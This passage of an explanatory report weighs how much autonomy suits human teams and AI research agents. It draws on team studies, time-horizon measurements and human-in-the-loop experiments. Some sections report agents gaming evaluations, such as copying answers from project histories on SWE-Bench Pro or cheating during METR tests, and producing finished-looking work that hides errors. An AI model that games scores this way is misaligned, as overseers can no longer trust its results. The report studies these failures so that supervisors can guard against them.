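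Judges still rated proposals from teams with full freedom as more novel than those from teams with no choice (3.4 versus 3.0 out of 7) and gave them more of the imaginary money (about $20,400 versus $14,100). Teams that chose only the idea got about $31,100. Teams with full freedom lost most of the advantage on feasibility and likely success. Boss and colleagues suggest that one person can supply a novel idea, but turning it into a convincing proposal takes a team that works well.

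### Why full freedom did less

Better ideas don't seem to explain why choosing an idea helped teams. Boss and colleagues had online workers rate short descriptions of 15 chosen ideas and the 15 assigned ones, and found no significant difference in quality. Part of the gain came from ideas that better matched the team's interests and skills. But teams with both freedoms reported the closest match, so a poor match can't be the reason they performed worse.

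The drop is too large to be explained by friends resembling each other. Students who chose their teammates did form less varied teams, with members more often of the same gender and from the same degree course, but the researchers found only weak signs that this held back the teams with both freedoms.

The favoured explanation is overconfidence. Teams that chose both their members and their idea rated their own chance of success almost 14 percentage points higher than teams that chose neither, while the judges saw almost no difference between the two. On this account, starting with friends and an idea of their own feels like success to a team, so they seek less criticism and work less.

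The evidence that the students were overconfident is stronger than the evidence that they put in less effort. Attendance, a crude measure of effort, didn't differ between the groups. The students gave their estimates after the final presentation, so we can't tell whether they were overconfident early enough for it to affect their work. Boss and colleagues turned to this explanation after the others had failed, and they describe their evidence for it as initial.

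The comparison with random assignment may also overstate the benefit of autonomy. A manager who knows her staff should match people to ideas better than random assignment does, so letting workers choose their own ideas would improve on her matches by less than it improved on random assignment for the students.

Boss and colleagues, using Bailyn's terms, classify choosing the idea as strategic autonomy and choosing teammates as operational autonomy. These beginners gained most from strategic autonomy, which Bailyn thought should come later. But they met with a mentor every week, and a bad idea cost nobody any money. A supervisor who pays for failed projects has more reason to grant operational autonomy first, as Bailyn proposed.

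### Teams that stop checking or asking

Overconfidence could make a team ignore outsiders, and teammates who trust each other may not check each other's work. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2004), Claus Langfred studied 71 self-managing teams of business students. Members of high-trust teams monitored each other little. These teams performed worse when each member also had a lot of individual autonomy, meaning the freedom to make decisions about their own part of the work alone.

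People who work closely together notice each other's mistakes in passing, but once they work alone, only deliberate checking catches those mistakes. Suppose three people each write one part of a report, each part has a 20% chance of a serious error, and colleagues who check a part catch three in four of these errors. All three parts will be free of serious errors 86% of the time with checking (0.95³) and 51% of the time without it (0.8³).

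Langfred did not assign trust or autonomy at random, and the students reported how they felt about each other only at the end of their four months together. The timing probably doesn't explain the result, because members of teams that have done badly tend to trust each other less, which would work against the pattern he found. In *Too much of a good thing*, a Washington University in St. Louis article about the study, Langfred concludes that every team needs at least some monitoring. A team could add monitoring without taking any decisions away from its members.

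A team can check its own work carefully and still waste months on a problem that someone elsewhere has solved. Haas (2010), in *The Double-Edged Swords of Autonomy and External Knowledge*, examined this risk in 96 project teams at an international development agency. The teams designed investment programmes or wrote technical analyses for governments. Members rated their team's share of influence over 20 decisions, including staffing, budget, pace and scope, from 1 (very little) to 5 (almost all). They also reported how much relevant knowledge they had gathered from outside the team.

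Panels of experts with no prior connection to the projects rated each team strategically, on how well the project served the agency's goals, and operationally, on whether the team had used time, money and skills sensibly. On average, teams with more autonomy got better strategic ratings but no better operational ones.

The averages hide how much the effect of autonomy depended on a team's outside knowledge. Haas's estimates imply that one standard deviation more autonomy cut the odds of a higher operational rating by about 70% for teams one standard deviation below the mean in outside knowledge, and roughly doubled the odds for teams one standard deviation above it. With only 96 teams these figures are rough, but a supervisor should notice that the effect changes direction. Autonomous teams used their resources better than more controlled ones if they sought outside knowledge, and worse if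 they kept to themselves. Pelz had described the same kind of isolation among autonomous scientists in loose departments.

Haas checked whether better teams had been given more autonomy and found that autonomy had little relation to experience or prior knowledge. These are imperfect measures of ability, so that explanation is less likely but still possible. The combination of autonomy and outside knowledge also seemed to matter more on novel, complex or hurried projects and on those for large clients. However, each comparison split the teams into halves of fewer than 50, and each difference was clear for at most one of the two ratings.

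Haas also tested directly for an inverted U by adding a squared term for autonomy to her analysis, and found no downturn in either rating. But the teams' autonomy scores ran only from 2.75 to 4.32, so she had no closely directed teams and none with nearly complete control. She couldn't have detected a fall in output that occurs only above 4.5.

### Officials who did better with less control

Studies of public officials found gains from autonomy where many people would expect harm. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger, 2018) compared management practices in the Nigerian civil service with engineers' independent assessments of 4,700 public projects. Organisations that gave officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those that relied more on incentives and monitoring completed fewer. A working paper with the same title reported that one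 standard deviation more autonomy went with 18% higher completion.

The effective sample is smaller than 4,700, because the researchers measured management in only 63 organisations. Well-run organisations may also attract more capable officials and trust them more, which could explain part of the relation. The International Growth Centre (IGC, 2014) wrote in a policy brief that autonomy increases completion, but a comparison of this kind can't support that causal claim.

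The IGC brief adds that the relation was stronger in organisations where more officials reported seeing corruption, even though freedom gives a dishonest official more chances to steal. One possible reason is that the monitors are corrupt too, in which case each extra approval is another opportunity for a bribe or a delay. *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, by Rasul, Rogger and Williams, found the same two relations across 3,600 projects in Ghana, a positive one for autonomy and a negative one for incentives and monitoring. That makes a fluke less likely, but the Ghanaian study has the same difficulty establishing cause and effect.

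In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat describe an experiment with the government of Punjab, in Pakistan, and 600 officers who buy supplies for public offices. They shifted authority from the monitors who approve purchases to some of the officers, chosen at random. These officers paid about 9% less for goods of the same quality.

Autonomy lowered prices more where the monitor tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, since an officer with a prompt monitor has less to gain from bypassing him. Performance bonuses, which the researchers tested separately, did little except where the monitor approved purchases promptly, because an officer who can't get a purchase approved has little use for a bonus. A supervisor deciding whether more autonomy will help can therefore start by looking at how long her own approvals take and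 how often they improve the decision.

Buying supplies is easier to judge than research, because a buyer can compare prices for the same item. The result also supports only operational autonomy, because the officers gained no freedom to choose what the office needed.

### What a real inverted U requires

Researchers often report that autonomy has a best level. *Daily team communication, manager role clarity and experienced autonomy in distributed teams* (2026) describes two studies that found curved relations. The first study related a team's autonomy to its manager's effectiveness, and the curve depended on how clearly the manager understood her own role. The second related autonomy to the team's coordination, with a curve that depended on daily communication within the team. The researchers concluded that both too little and too much autonomy can do harm.

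A curved relationship between autonomy and output doesn't by itself show that too much autonomy lowers output. Output may rise quickly at first, then more slowly, and never fall. The difference matters a lot to a supervisor, because extra autonomy at worst adds nothing if the curve levels off, but reduces output past the peak of an inverted U.

The usual method is to fit an equation with a squared term, such as y = a + bx − cx², and to report an inverted U if c is significantly greater than zero. Lind and Mehlum (2010) showed in *With or Without U?* why this is too lenient, and Haans, Pieters and He (2016) set out stricter conditions for management research in *Thinking about U*. Three things have to hold:

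- Output rises significantly with autonomy at the lowest levels in the data.
- Output falls significantly with autonomy at the highest levels in the data.
- The turning point lies well inside the data, with enough cases on both sides of it.

Suppose a study measures autonomy (x) on a scale from 1 to 5 and estimates output (y) as y = 2 + 0.9x − 0.1x². The slope is 0.9 − 0.2x, which reaches zero at x = 4.5, so estimated output peaks at an autonomy level of 4.5.

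| Autonomy x | Output y | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | +0.7 |
| 3 | 3.8 | +0.3 |
| 4.5 | 4.025 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | −0.1 |

Output rises by 1.225 on the way to the peak and falls by only 0.025 after it. Suppose the squared term has a standard error of 0.03. It is then more than three standard errors from zero, and many researchers would report an inverted U. But if the slope at x = 5 has a standard error of 0.13, its 95% interval runs from about −0.35 to +0.15. The data are then compatible with a fall, a plateau or a continued rise, so the study meets the first condition but not the second.

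This curve also shows that a study can miss the peak if all its teams score below it. If the curve described Haas's teams exactly, she would have found only a rise, because her most autonomous team scored 4.32 and the curve peaks at 4.5.

Testing both slopes can still suggest a decline where there is none, because a squared term forces the fitted line into a symmetrical arch. Suppose average output at the five levels of autonomy is 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, so that more autonomy helps up to the middle level and then makes no difference. The best-fitting arch peaks at about 4.2 and has a slope of about −0.36 at the highest level. With a large enough sample, that slope would be statistically significant even though output never falls.

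Uri Simonsohn (2018) proposed a remedy in *Two Lines*, which is to divide the data at a break point and fit a separate straight line to each part. An inverted U requires the first line to rise significantly and the second to fall significantly. With averages of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 and a break at the third level, the first line has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0, so the claim of an inverted U correctly fails.

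None of the studies described here meets all three conditions for output. Haas comes closest to a proper test and found no downturn. The Nigerian and Ghanaian studies report a single upward relation. Bandiera and colleagues compared officers with and without extra authority, but a comparison of two levels can't show a curve. Langfred's result concerns a combination of trust, autonomy and weak monitoring. The 2026 studies of distributed teams measured managers' effectiveness and coordination, so even a steep fall in either wouldn't show that teams produce less.

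Boss and colleagues provide the only randomised evidence that scores can fall as autonomy increases. Students scored significantly higher when they chose their idea than when they had no choice, but significantly lower again when they chose both their idea and their teammates. This is good evidence against handing over both decisions together. The apparent inverted U is only weak evidence that autonomy in general has a best level, because the two steps hand over different decisions and the pattern depends on their order. If students had first gained the freedom to choose teammates, adding the choice of idea would have shown no clear fall.

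A stricter test would need at least three levels of the same kind of autonomy, assigned at random. A researcher would need about 175 teams at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.3 standard deviations between two levels, with one score per team. Few employers could arrange that with people. With a research agent, a supervisor can repeat the same task many times at each level, and the main constraints are computing and the time it takes to judge the results.

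## How agents' errors differ from people's

Motivation matters least of the three channels in the economic models when the worker is a research agent. A supervisor who imposes a rule on an agent doesn't risk the resentment that Falk and Kosfeld saw in their players, and she doesn't have to pay the agent for giving up its freedom. An agent's effort depends mostly on its training, its instructions and how much computing it is given, and probably very little on how often she overrules it. Early failure is also less of a problem. A scientist may avoid a risky method because a bad year would hurt his career, but a supervisor can tell one agent to try the conventional filter and another to try the new one, though running both takes more computing.

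This weakens the case for autonomy. The remaining reasons for it are that the supervisor saves time, work doesn't stop to wait for her, and the agent may know things she doesn't.

An agent can read every log file in the project, but it can't know what its human colleagues know and haven't written down, such as that last year's test had a faulty answer key. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* (2025) describes this pattern in GDPval, in which experts blindly compared work by AI models and people on tasks from 44 occupations. Models did well when they were given the brief, the data and all the requirements, and less well in occupations that involve working out what a client really wants.

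Those models are now old, and the gap may have narrowed. Agents have learned to use some very local knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that several teams had held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, that attendance had dropped during the year, and that one team had stopped holding them. The company attributes this to agents that are good at fixing problems in its internal systems. Code and logs record most of what an agent needs for that job. A supervisor can therefore improve an agent's decisions with little effort by writing down what everyone in the laboratory knows.

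An agent has no salary or reputation to put ahead of its supervisor's aim, but its work can still diverge from that aim. It can misread the assignment, build on its own mistake, or raise its score without doing the work.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, recorded how long people took to complete them, and fitted a curve to each agent's success at different task lengths. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Task length is measured in human working time, so a one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people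 an hour, however long the agent takes.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it would succeed four times in five, was 15 minutes.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the decline. Suppose a long task is a chain of small steps, all of which have to go right, and the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of the task. If λ is the error rate per hour, the chance of success on a task of t hours is

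S(t) = e^(−λt).

With a constant failure rate of λ = 0.1 per hour of task length, an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of seven-hour tasks and 25% of fourteen-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. The 50% horizon is 0.693/λ and the 80% horizon is 0.223/λ, so the 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the measured ratio was about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Kwa and colleagues found ratios between a quarter and a sixth across models, so a third is probably too high.

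In this model, λ counts only mistakes that ruin the result, so a bug that the agent fixes ten minutes later is not included. A low λ can therefore mean that an agent makes few mistakes or that it recovers well from them. Ord took the model's good fit as a sign that agents at the time were not very good at recovering.

People seemed to do better on long tasks. The people in METR's data succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant error rate, they would have succeeded on fewer than 1% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the data combine people of different ability. Weak performers fail early and strong ones keep succeeding, so the combined success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, even if each person's error rate is constant.

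### Testing the constant rate on real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents used by its own researchers completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures are a rough guide, and OpenAI was assessing its own products.

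This calculation is original to this report and uses the midpoints of the two ranges, 3 and 6 hours, as typical lengths. The October success rate of 46% at 3 hours implies λ = 0.26 per hour. The model then predicts a success rate of 0.46², or 21%, at 6 hours.

| Month | Reported, 2–4 hours | Predicted, 4–8 hours | Reported, 4–8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 5% | 13% |
| October | 46% | 21% | 35% |

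In both months, agents did much better on the longer tasks than a constant rate predicts. The midpoints are guesses, but the prediction depends only on their ratio. For a constant rate to predict 35%, that ratio would have to be about 1.35 instead of 2, for example 3.5 hours and 4.7 hours. The tasks would have to bunch close to the four-hour boundary on both sides, which seems unlikely.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks would explain the difference well. If each task has a constant error rate, 0.06 per hour for half the tasks and 0.9 per hour for the other half, overall success is 45% at 3 hours and 35% at 6 hours, almost exactly what OpenAI reported for October. The average falls slowly between those times because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by 3 hours, and most of the easy ones still haven't failed by 6.

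Researchers' choices could have the same effect. If researchers readily hand over two-hour tasks but give an agent a day's work only when it looks suitable, the longer tasks will be easier for their length. OpenAI's task mix also changed between March and October. As The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) explains, better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have raised the success rates, so we can't attribute the whole doubling on shorter tasks to the agents.

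Poor estimates of human time may flatten the curve further by putting some three-hour tasks among the longer ones and some six-hour tasks among the shorter ones, which brings the two success rates closer together. In the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. This overstates every success rate if uncertain tasks fail more often than the rest. OpenAI updated the method for November.

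### Does the error rate change during a task?

Agents may also actually become less likely to fail as a task goes on, perhaps because the early decisions about what to do are the riskiest. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew his earlier hypothesis of a constant failure rate.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this conclusion doesn't follow from METR's curves. Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve whether the error rate within each task is constant, falling or rising, and a larger sample doesn't distinguish between these cases. Running the same task several times can help. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of the same three-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a six-hour task succeeds, because each requires six hours without a fatal mistake. This holds even if some tasks are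 harder than others, as long as the mix of difficulty is similar at both lengths.

If an agent's error rate stayed constant during a task, its 50% horizon for succeeding in four runs out of four would be four times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, so runs of the same task succeed together more often than they would under a constant rate. In Zhao's model, this suggests that the error rate rises during a task, whereas Ord's revised view is that it falls. The result could also mean that the time a task takes people is a loose measure of its difficulty. For five leading models in METR's older data set, Zhao's estimates are inconsistent with both a constant and a falling average rate, but in the newer data set the conclusion depends on how METR obtained the human times.

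Zhao's result also requires that a long task behaves like a shorter one that simply continues, which nobody can check with tasks observed at only one length. So it is still unclear whether fatal mistakes become rarer or more common as a task goes on. A supervisor would review early in the first case and later in the second. She can reasonably plan with a constant λ if she estimates it from tasks about as long as the ones she plans to hand over.

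### Benchmarks and work inside the laboratories

Estimates of λ from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, may be much too low for real work. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of tasks that agents inside those companies can complete with 80% success. The estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own data imply, because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates that start from METR's benchmark are 41 times longer than the figure for Google and 33 times longer than the one for OpenAI.

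Naam says the gap is growing and attributes it to how people build benchmarks. A task with an automatic score needs a clear right answer, which much real work doesn't have. Kwa and colleagues had already noticed that agents struggled in "messier" settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

Part of the gap may come from how human time is measured. METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates of human time refer to their own experts, correcting for a tenfold difference would reduce the gap from 33 times to about three at OpenAI and from 41 times to about four at Google, which is still large.

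People wouldn't have a long 80% horizon either, since those in METR's data failed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring an agent's horizon as the longest task length at which it is more reliable than people. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The comparison with people is a fair reason not to treat 16 minutes as a sign of incompetence, but it doesn't make the benchmark a good guide to real work. To judge agents' real work, we would need to know how often a colleague who received the same request, and couldn't ask questions, would have delivered what the researcher wanted.

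The constant rate also fits Naam's figure poorly at short lengths. The rate of 0.26 per hour from OpenAI's three-hour tasks implies 80% success at 52 minutes, more than three times his estimate. A Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ), allows the apparent rate to fall with length when κ is below 1. The curve through both of OpenAI's October figures has κ = 0.44 and reaches 80% at about 10 minutes, much closer to Naam's estimate. A supervisor who extrapolates from three-hour tasks with a constant rate will therefore trust the agent too much on short tasks and too little on long ones.

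It is safer for a supervisor to keep a record of her own agent's results. Thirty tasks are enough for a rough first estimate. If the agent succeeds at half of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 68%.

### Success depends on the kind of task

Agents' success rates vary widely by type of task, which an average would hide. OpenAI's November report gives rates for three types, and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on the report, gives rates for two more.

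| Kind of task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Agents tend to do best at reading something and reporting on it, and worst at building or starting something that has to work afterwards. Task length may explain some of this difference, since checking on a run usually takes less time than writing a serving system.

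People's abilities are uneven too, but we have a lifetime of practice in guessing how. If a supervisor hears that a colleague can explain every detail of the training system, she will expect him to be able to launch a run. If she expects the same of an agent because it answers technical questions well, she may be badly wrong.

In the filter project, the agent might have to build the test, launch the training runs and monitor them, with success rates of 29%, 35% and 79%. If failures at the three steps are unrelated, it completes all three about 8% of the time. However much the failures overlap, it can't succeed more than 29% of the time. A supervisor with a spare hour should spend it on the test before the runs start, because the agent is much less likely to build the test correctly than to notice a crash.

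A topic's familiarity may matter as much as the kind of work. Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, studied economics papers that agents wrote for the University of Zurich's Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, in which agents analyse the effects of economic policies and their papers compete with people's in a tournament. Zampa compared each paper's abstract with the existing literature and found that agents' papers did better where the literature was dense. Judges may find conventional papers easier to approve of, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that unusual papers contain more mistakes.

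Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein recommend freedom in the early stages of research, partly because a free scientist may open a new line of work. This reasoning is harder to apply to agents if they do their best work in areas many people have already studied, because they are then least reliable on new lines of work. A supervisor can still let an agent explore, but she should check unusual ideas more closely than standard ones and expect the agent to lean towards well-known methods when it chooses freely.

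### Work that looks finished

Problems in a human assistant's work are often visible in the writing. A rushed report has gaps, and an assistant who doesn't understand the method writes about it vaguely. An agent can produce a complete, fluent report with tables and a confident conclusion even when the comparison behind it is unsound. According to TechRadar's account of OpenAI's November report, assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct.

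In October 2026, OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and other work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others that day. We can't work out an error rate from this, since readers don't check every manuscript equally hard, but it shows how a small mistake can spread to later results that build on it.

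A polished appearance is weak evidence that an agent's result is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 46% of an agent's results are right, and that 95% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones look finished. A finished-looking result is then right 54% of the time, only slightly above the original 46%. If the supervisor instead reruns the key comparison, and this check passes 95% of right results but only 10% of wrong ones, a result that passes is right 89% of the time. Her time would be better spent checking the one or two steps that would invalidate the conclusion if they were wrong than reading the prose.

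Automated tests can help, but they need checking too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used programming test, and found that about 30% of its tasks were flawed. Some tests passed incomplete solutions, and others rejected correct ones. In one case, the instructions asked for one space and the hidden test expected two. Five experienced developers counted 249 flawed tasks out of 731, while a parallel review, in which AI agents examined each case before a human researcher decided, counted 200. The developers' higher count is a reason not to leave the checking of tests mainly to agents.

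Scientists already check AI answers more often when the request is harder. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), who all have ties to ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT in *Science at the Frontier*. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise. They may also have checked answers to the other two-thirds without typing anything into the chat. Most of the conversations were about reading and writing, where mistakes are easier to see than in the results of a week of experiments.

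### Raising the score without doing the work

Agents sometimes score well on a measure of success in a way that defeats its purpose. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from the histories of real software projects, and those histories can contain the correct solution. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, dropped the test in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied the answer from the history instead of solving the problem. In the filter project, an agent could similarly copy the answers to the science questions from a shared folder into the training text.

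Both people and agents game measures, but a student who copies answers usually knows he is breaking a rule and may worry about his reputation. Developers train agents partly by rewarding successful results, so an agent may take any route to a high score that its training didn't discourage. This is the closest thing software has to a motivation problem, and it begins in training, before the supervisor assigns any work.

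Gaming also makes an agent's capability hard to measure. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and warned that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before publication, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent.

The same runs can give three very different horizons, depending on how we treat them. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of eight hours each, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 40. The horizons below are invented for illustration and assume a constant error rate.

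| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Success rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60% | 10.9 hours |
| Leave them out | 50% | 8 hours |
| Count them as failures | 40% | 6.1 hours |

A supervisor who has to rely on the result should count cases where the agent cheated as failures, because she can't use a result obtained by cheating. Someone who wants to know what the agent could do under better rules might leave those cases out, although the agent may have cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve. All three figures are too high if some cheating went unnoticed.

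The best protection is to make cheating difficult before work starts. The supervisor can keep the test answers out of the agent's reach, stop it from editing the scoring program, and hold back a second test for her own use. If the agent's filter raises the score on the first test but not on the second, she should read the record of the agent's work before she trusts either result.

### Errors that copies share

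Supervisors who doubt a piece of work often ask for a second opinion. This works because two people rarely make all the same mistakes. Two copies of one model have had the same training, so if it left one with a wrong idea about how to repeat an experiment, the other will have it too.

Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that in 83% of cases an agent's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. Some tasks are harder than their length suggests, and a broken scoring program makes every run fail, so the excess doesn't have to come from a shared misunderstanding. Whatever the reason, running the agent again gives the supervisor less new information than she might expect.

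If three copies of an agent each get a question wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.8% of cases. A supervisor can then put a lot of trust in a unanimous answer. But if every copy gets the same 10% of questions wrong, and errs independently on the rest often enough to bring its total to 20%, all three will be wrong in about 10% of cases. Adding more copies would hardly reduce that figure, because they would get the same questions wrong too.

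If several copies of an agent misread a test in the same way, their results will agree, and the supervisor may take this as confirmation. Human assistants who each misread the test differently will produce conflicting results, which alert her to a problem. This matters because many researchers now run several agents at once. According to The Rundown AI, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four simultaneous agents in October.

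She learns more from a check that can fail for different reasons than the agent does than from asking another copy of it. The check could be a review by a person or by another developer's model, or a calculation with a known answer. In the filter project, she could ask the agent to compare two models she knows are identical. If it reports a clear difference, something in its method is wrong. Models from different developers may also share mistakes, since they learn from much of the same text, so a second developer's model may not be a fully independent check.

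When a supervisor finds an error in one agent's work, she should check every project where another copy of that agent faced the same decision. A person's mistake is often his own, so correcting it may be enough, but copies of an agent may all make the same mistake. One correction to their shared instructions may then prevent it in all of them.

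## What happens to output when people direct agents more or less

A developer can test whether an agent needs direction by running it on the same tasks with and without a person's help. This is far cheaper than the same experiment with employees, but few comparisons have been published, and most are small. They also test very different kinds of help, from one idea at the start to a person taking over the keyboard.

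### Starting from a person's idea

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the largest comparison between agents that started from a human researcher's idea and agents that chose their own. The agents were asked to correct ten kinds of fault in small language models, such as stating falsehoods under pressure or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic.

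Each agent proposes a training method, writes the code and trains the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then tests the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it works out how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore counts as 0.5. The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark. A method that scores 0.5 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third gets 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.33. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly damage the model's general abilities.

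Chen and colleagues found that agents did about equally well whether they started from a human's idea or chose their own direction. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 runs from one of these ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 other runs on the same faults and models. Giving five parallel agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

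This is good evidence against paying researchers to suggest a first idea for this kind of task, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of direction. The agents had to try the human idea first but could then drop it, and nobody commented on their work afterwards. Both sets of agents also read the same survey of earlier research, so the human ideas may have added little to what the agents already knew. People had also already made the main strategic decisions, namely which fault to correct, how to measure success and which methods to forbid.

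Access to other agents' results seemed to matter more. When Chen and colleagues stopped five agents from reading each other's findings, the agents' score on one fault fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the survey of earlier research lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance, but they fit Haas's finding that autonomous teams do better when they seek outside knowledge.

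A supervisor can also direct a search with a rule instead of an idea. Left alone, the agents tended to settle on one approach, and 98% of their methods for reducing agreement with false beliefs were the same basic type. In two extra runs, a second model rejected proposals that weren't novel enough. The winning methods were more novel and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. But in a broader test of behaviour, the novel method did much better on one fault and worse on the other.

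### Help while the agent works

A person who can step in during the work may have a much larger effect. *ProSoftArena* (2026) compares agents working alone in professional software with the same agents when a person can take over. On one level of tasks in VSCode, a code editor, takeovers raised the success rate of a fairly weak model, Qwen2.5-VL, from 6.7% to 66.7% and cut the average number of steps from 44.6 to 12.5. Gains were smaller on easier tasks and for the stronger model, GPT-5.

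Some of that gain is the person's own work, because people who take over operate the software themselves. The sample may also be small, since the two percentages are consistent with 1 and 10 successes out of 15. The tasks are office and programming work, where a person can often see at once that something has gone wrong.

The same experiment also tested having people help only when the agent asked. This brought limited gains, mainly because the agents rarely asked. A supervisor who waits for questions will therefore hear about few of the problems.

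*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier comparison that is closer to research. Its system takes a person's research idea through a literature review, experiments and a written report. In autonomous mode, the person supplies the idea and does not intervene again. In co-pilot mode, a researcher reviews the work after each subtask and either lets the system continue or sends the work back with notes.

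The autonomous papers covered five questions, such as whether language models are sensitive to word order in multiple-choice tests. Ten volunteer PhD students reviewed three papers each. In co-pilot mode, each researcher produced one paper on one of those five questions and one on a topic of their own, and outside researchers scored both. Before they are combined, the reported co-pilot averages are all multiples of a quarter, which would fit four researchers producing eight papers.

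Schmidgall and colleagues compare the co-pilot papers with the average for three models, but the co-pilots mostly used one of them, o1-mini. The table therefore compares the co-pilot papers with the autonomous scores for o1-mini.

| Score from outside reviewers | Autonomous | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, out of 10 | 3.8 | 4.38 |
| Quality, out of 4 | 2.3 | 2.75 |
| Soundness, out of 4 | 1.7 | 2.38 |
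| Clarity, out of 4 | 2.1 | 2.63 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| Contribution, out of 4 | 2.2 | 2.13 |

Human help seems to have made the papers sounder and clearer, but not more important. With so few papers, even the overall gain of 0.58 could be due to chance. Both modes scored well below 5.85, the average for papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024, a leading AI conference.

The co-pilots were less impressed than the outside reviewers. They rated their papers' experiments at 2.38 out of 5, while the students had given o1-mini's autonomous papers 3.2. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower rating to the difficulty of getting the agents to carry out a researcher's exact plan. People who start with a plan are also likely to judge the results more harshly than outsiders.

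Counting the co-pilot's time makes the gain look less attractive. An autonomous paper cost $7.51 in model fees. A co-pilot paid $100 an hour who spent ten minutes on each of the seven subtasks would add about $117, making each paper more than 16 times as expensive. The models are also long out of date, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much human direction helps today.

Other studies have found similar results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) summarises several in which agents with a person's help outperformed fully autonomous ones, though in one study communication problems increased the number of steps. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) calls collaboration under human control the most reliable way to use these systems. Part of its evidence is a randomised study in which AI feedback improved people's reviews of conference papers. This supports letting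 AI help people, but it doesn't show how closely people should direct an agent.

### Six days with almost no direction

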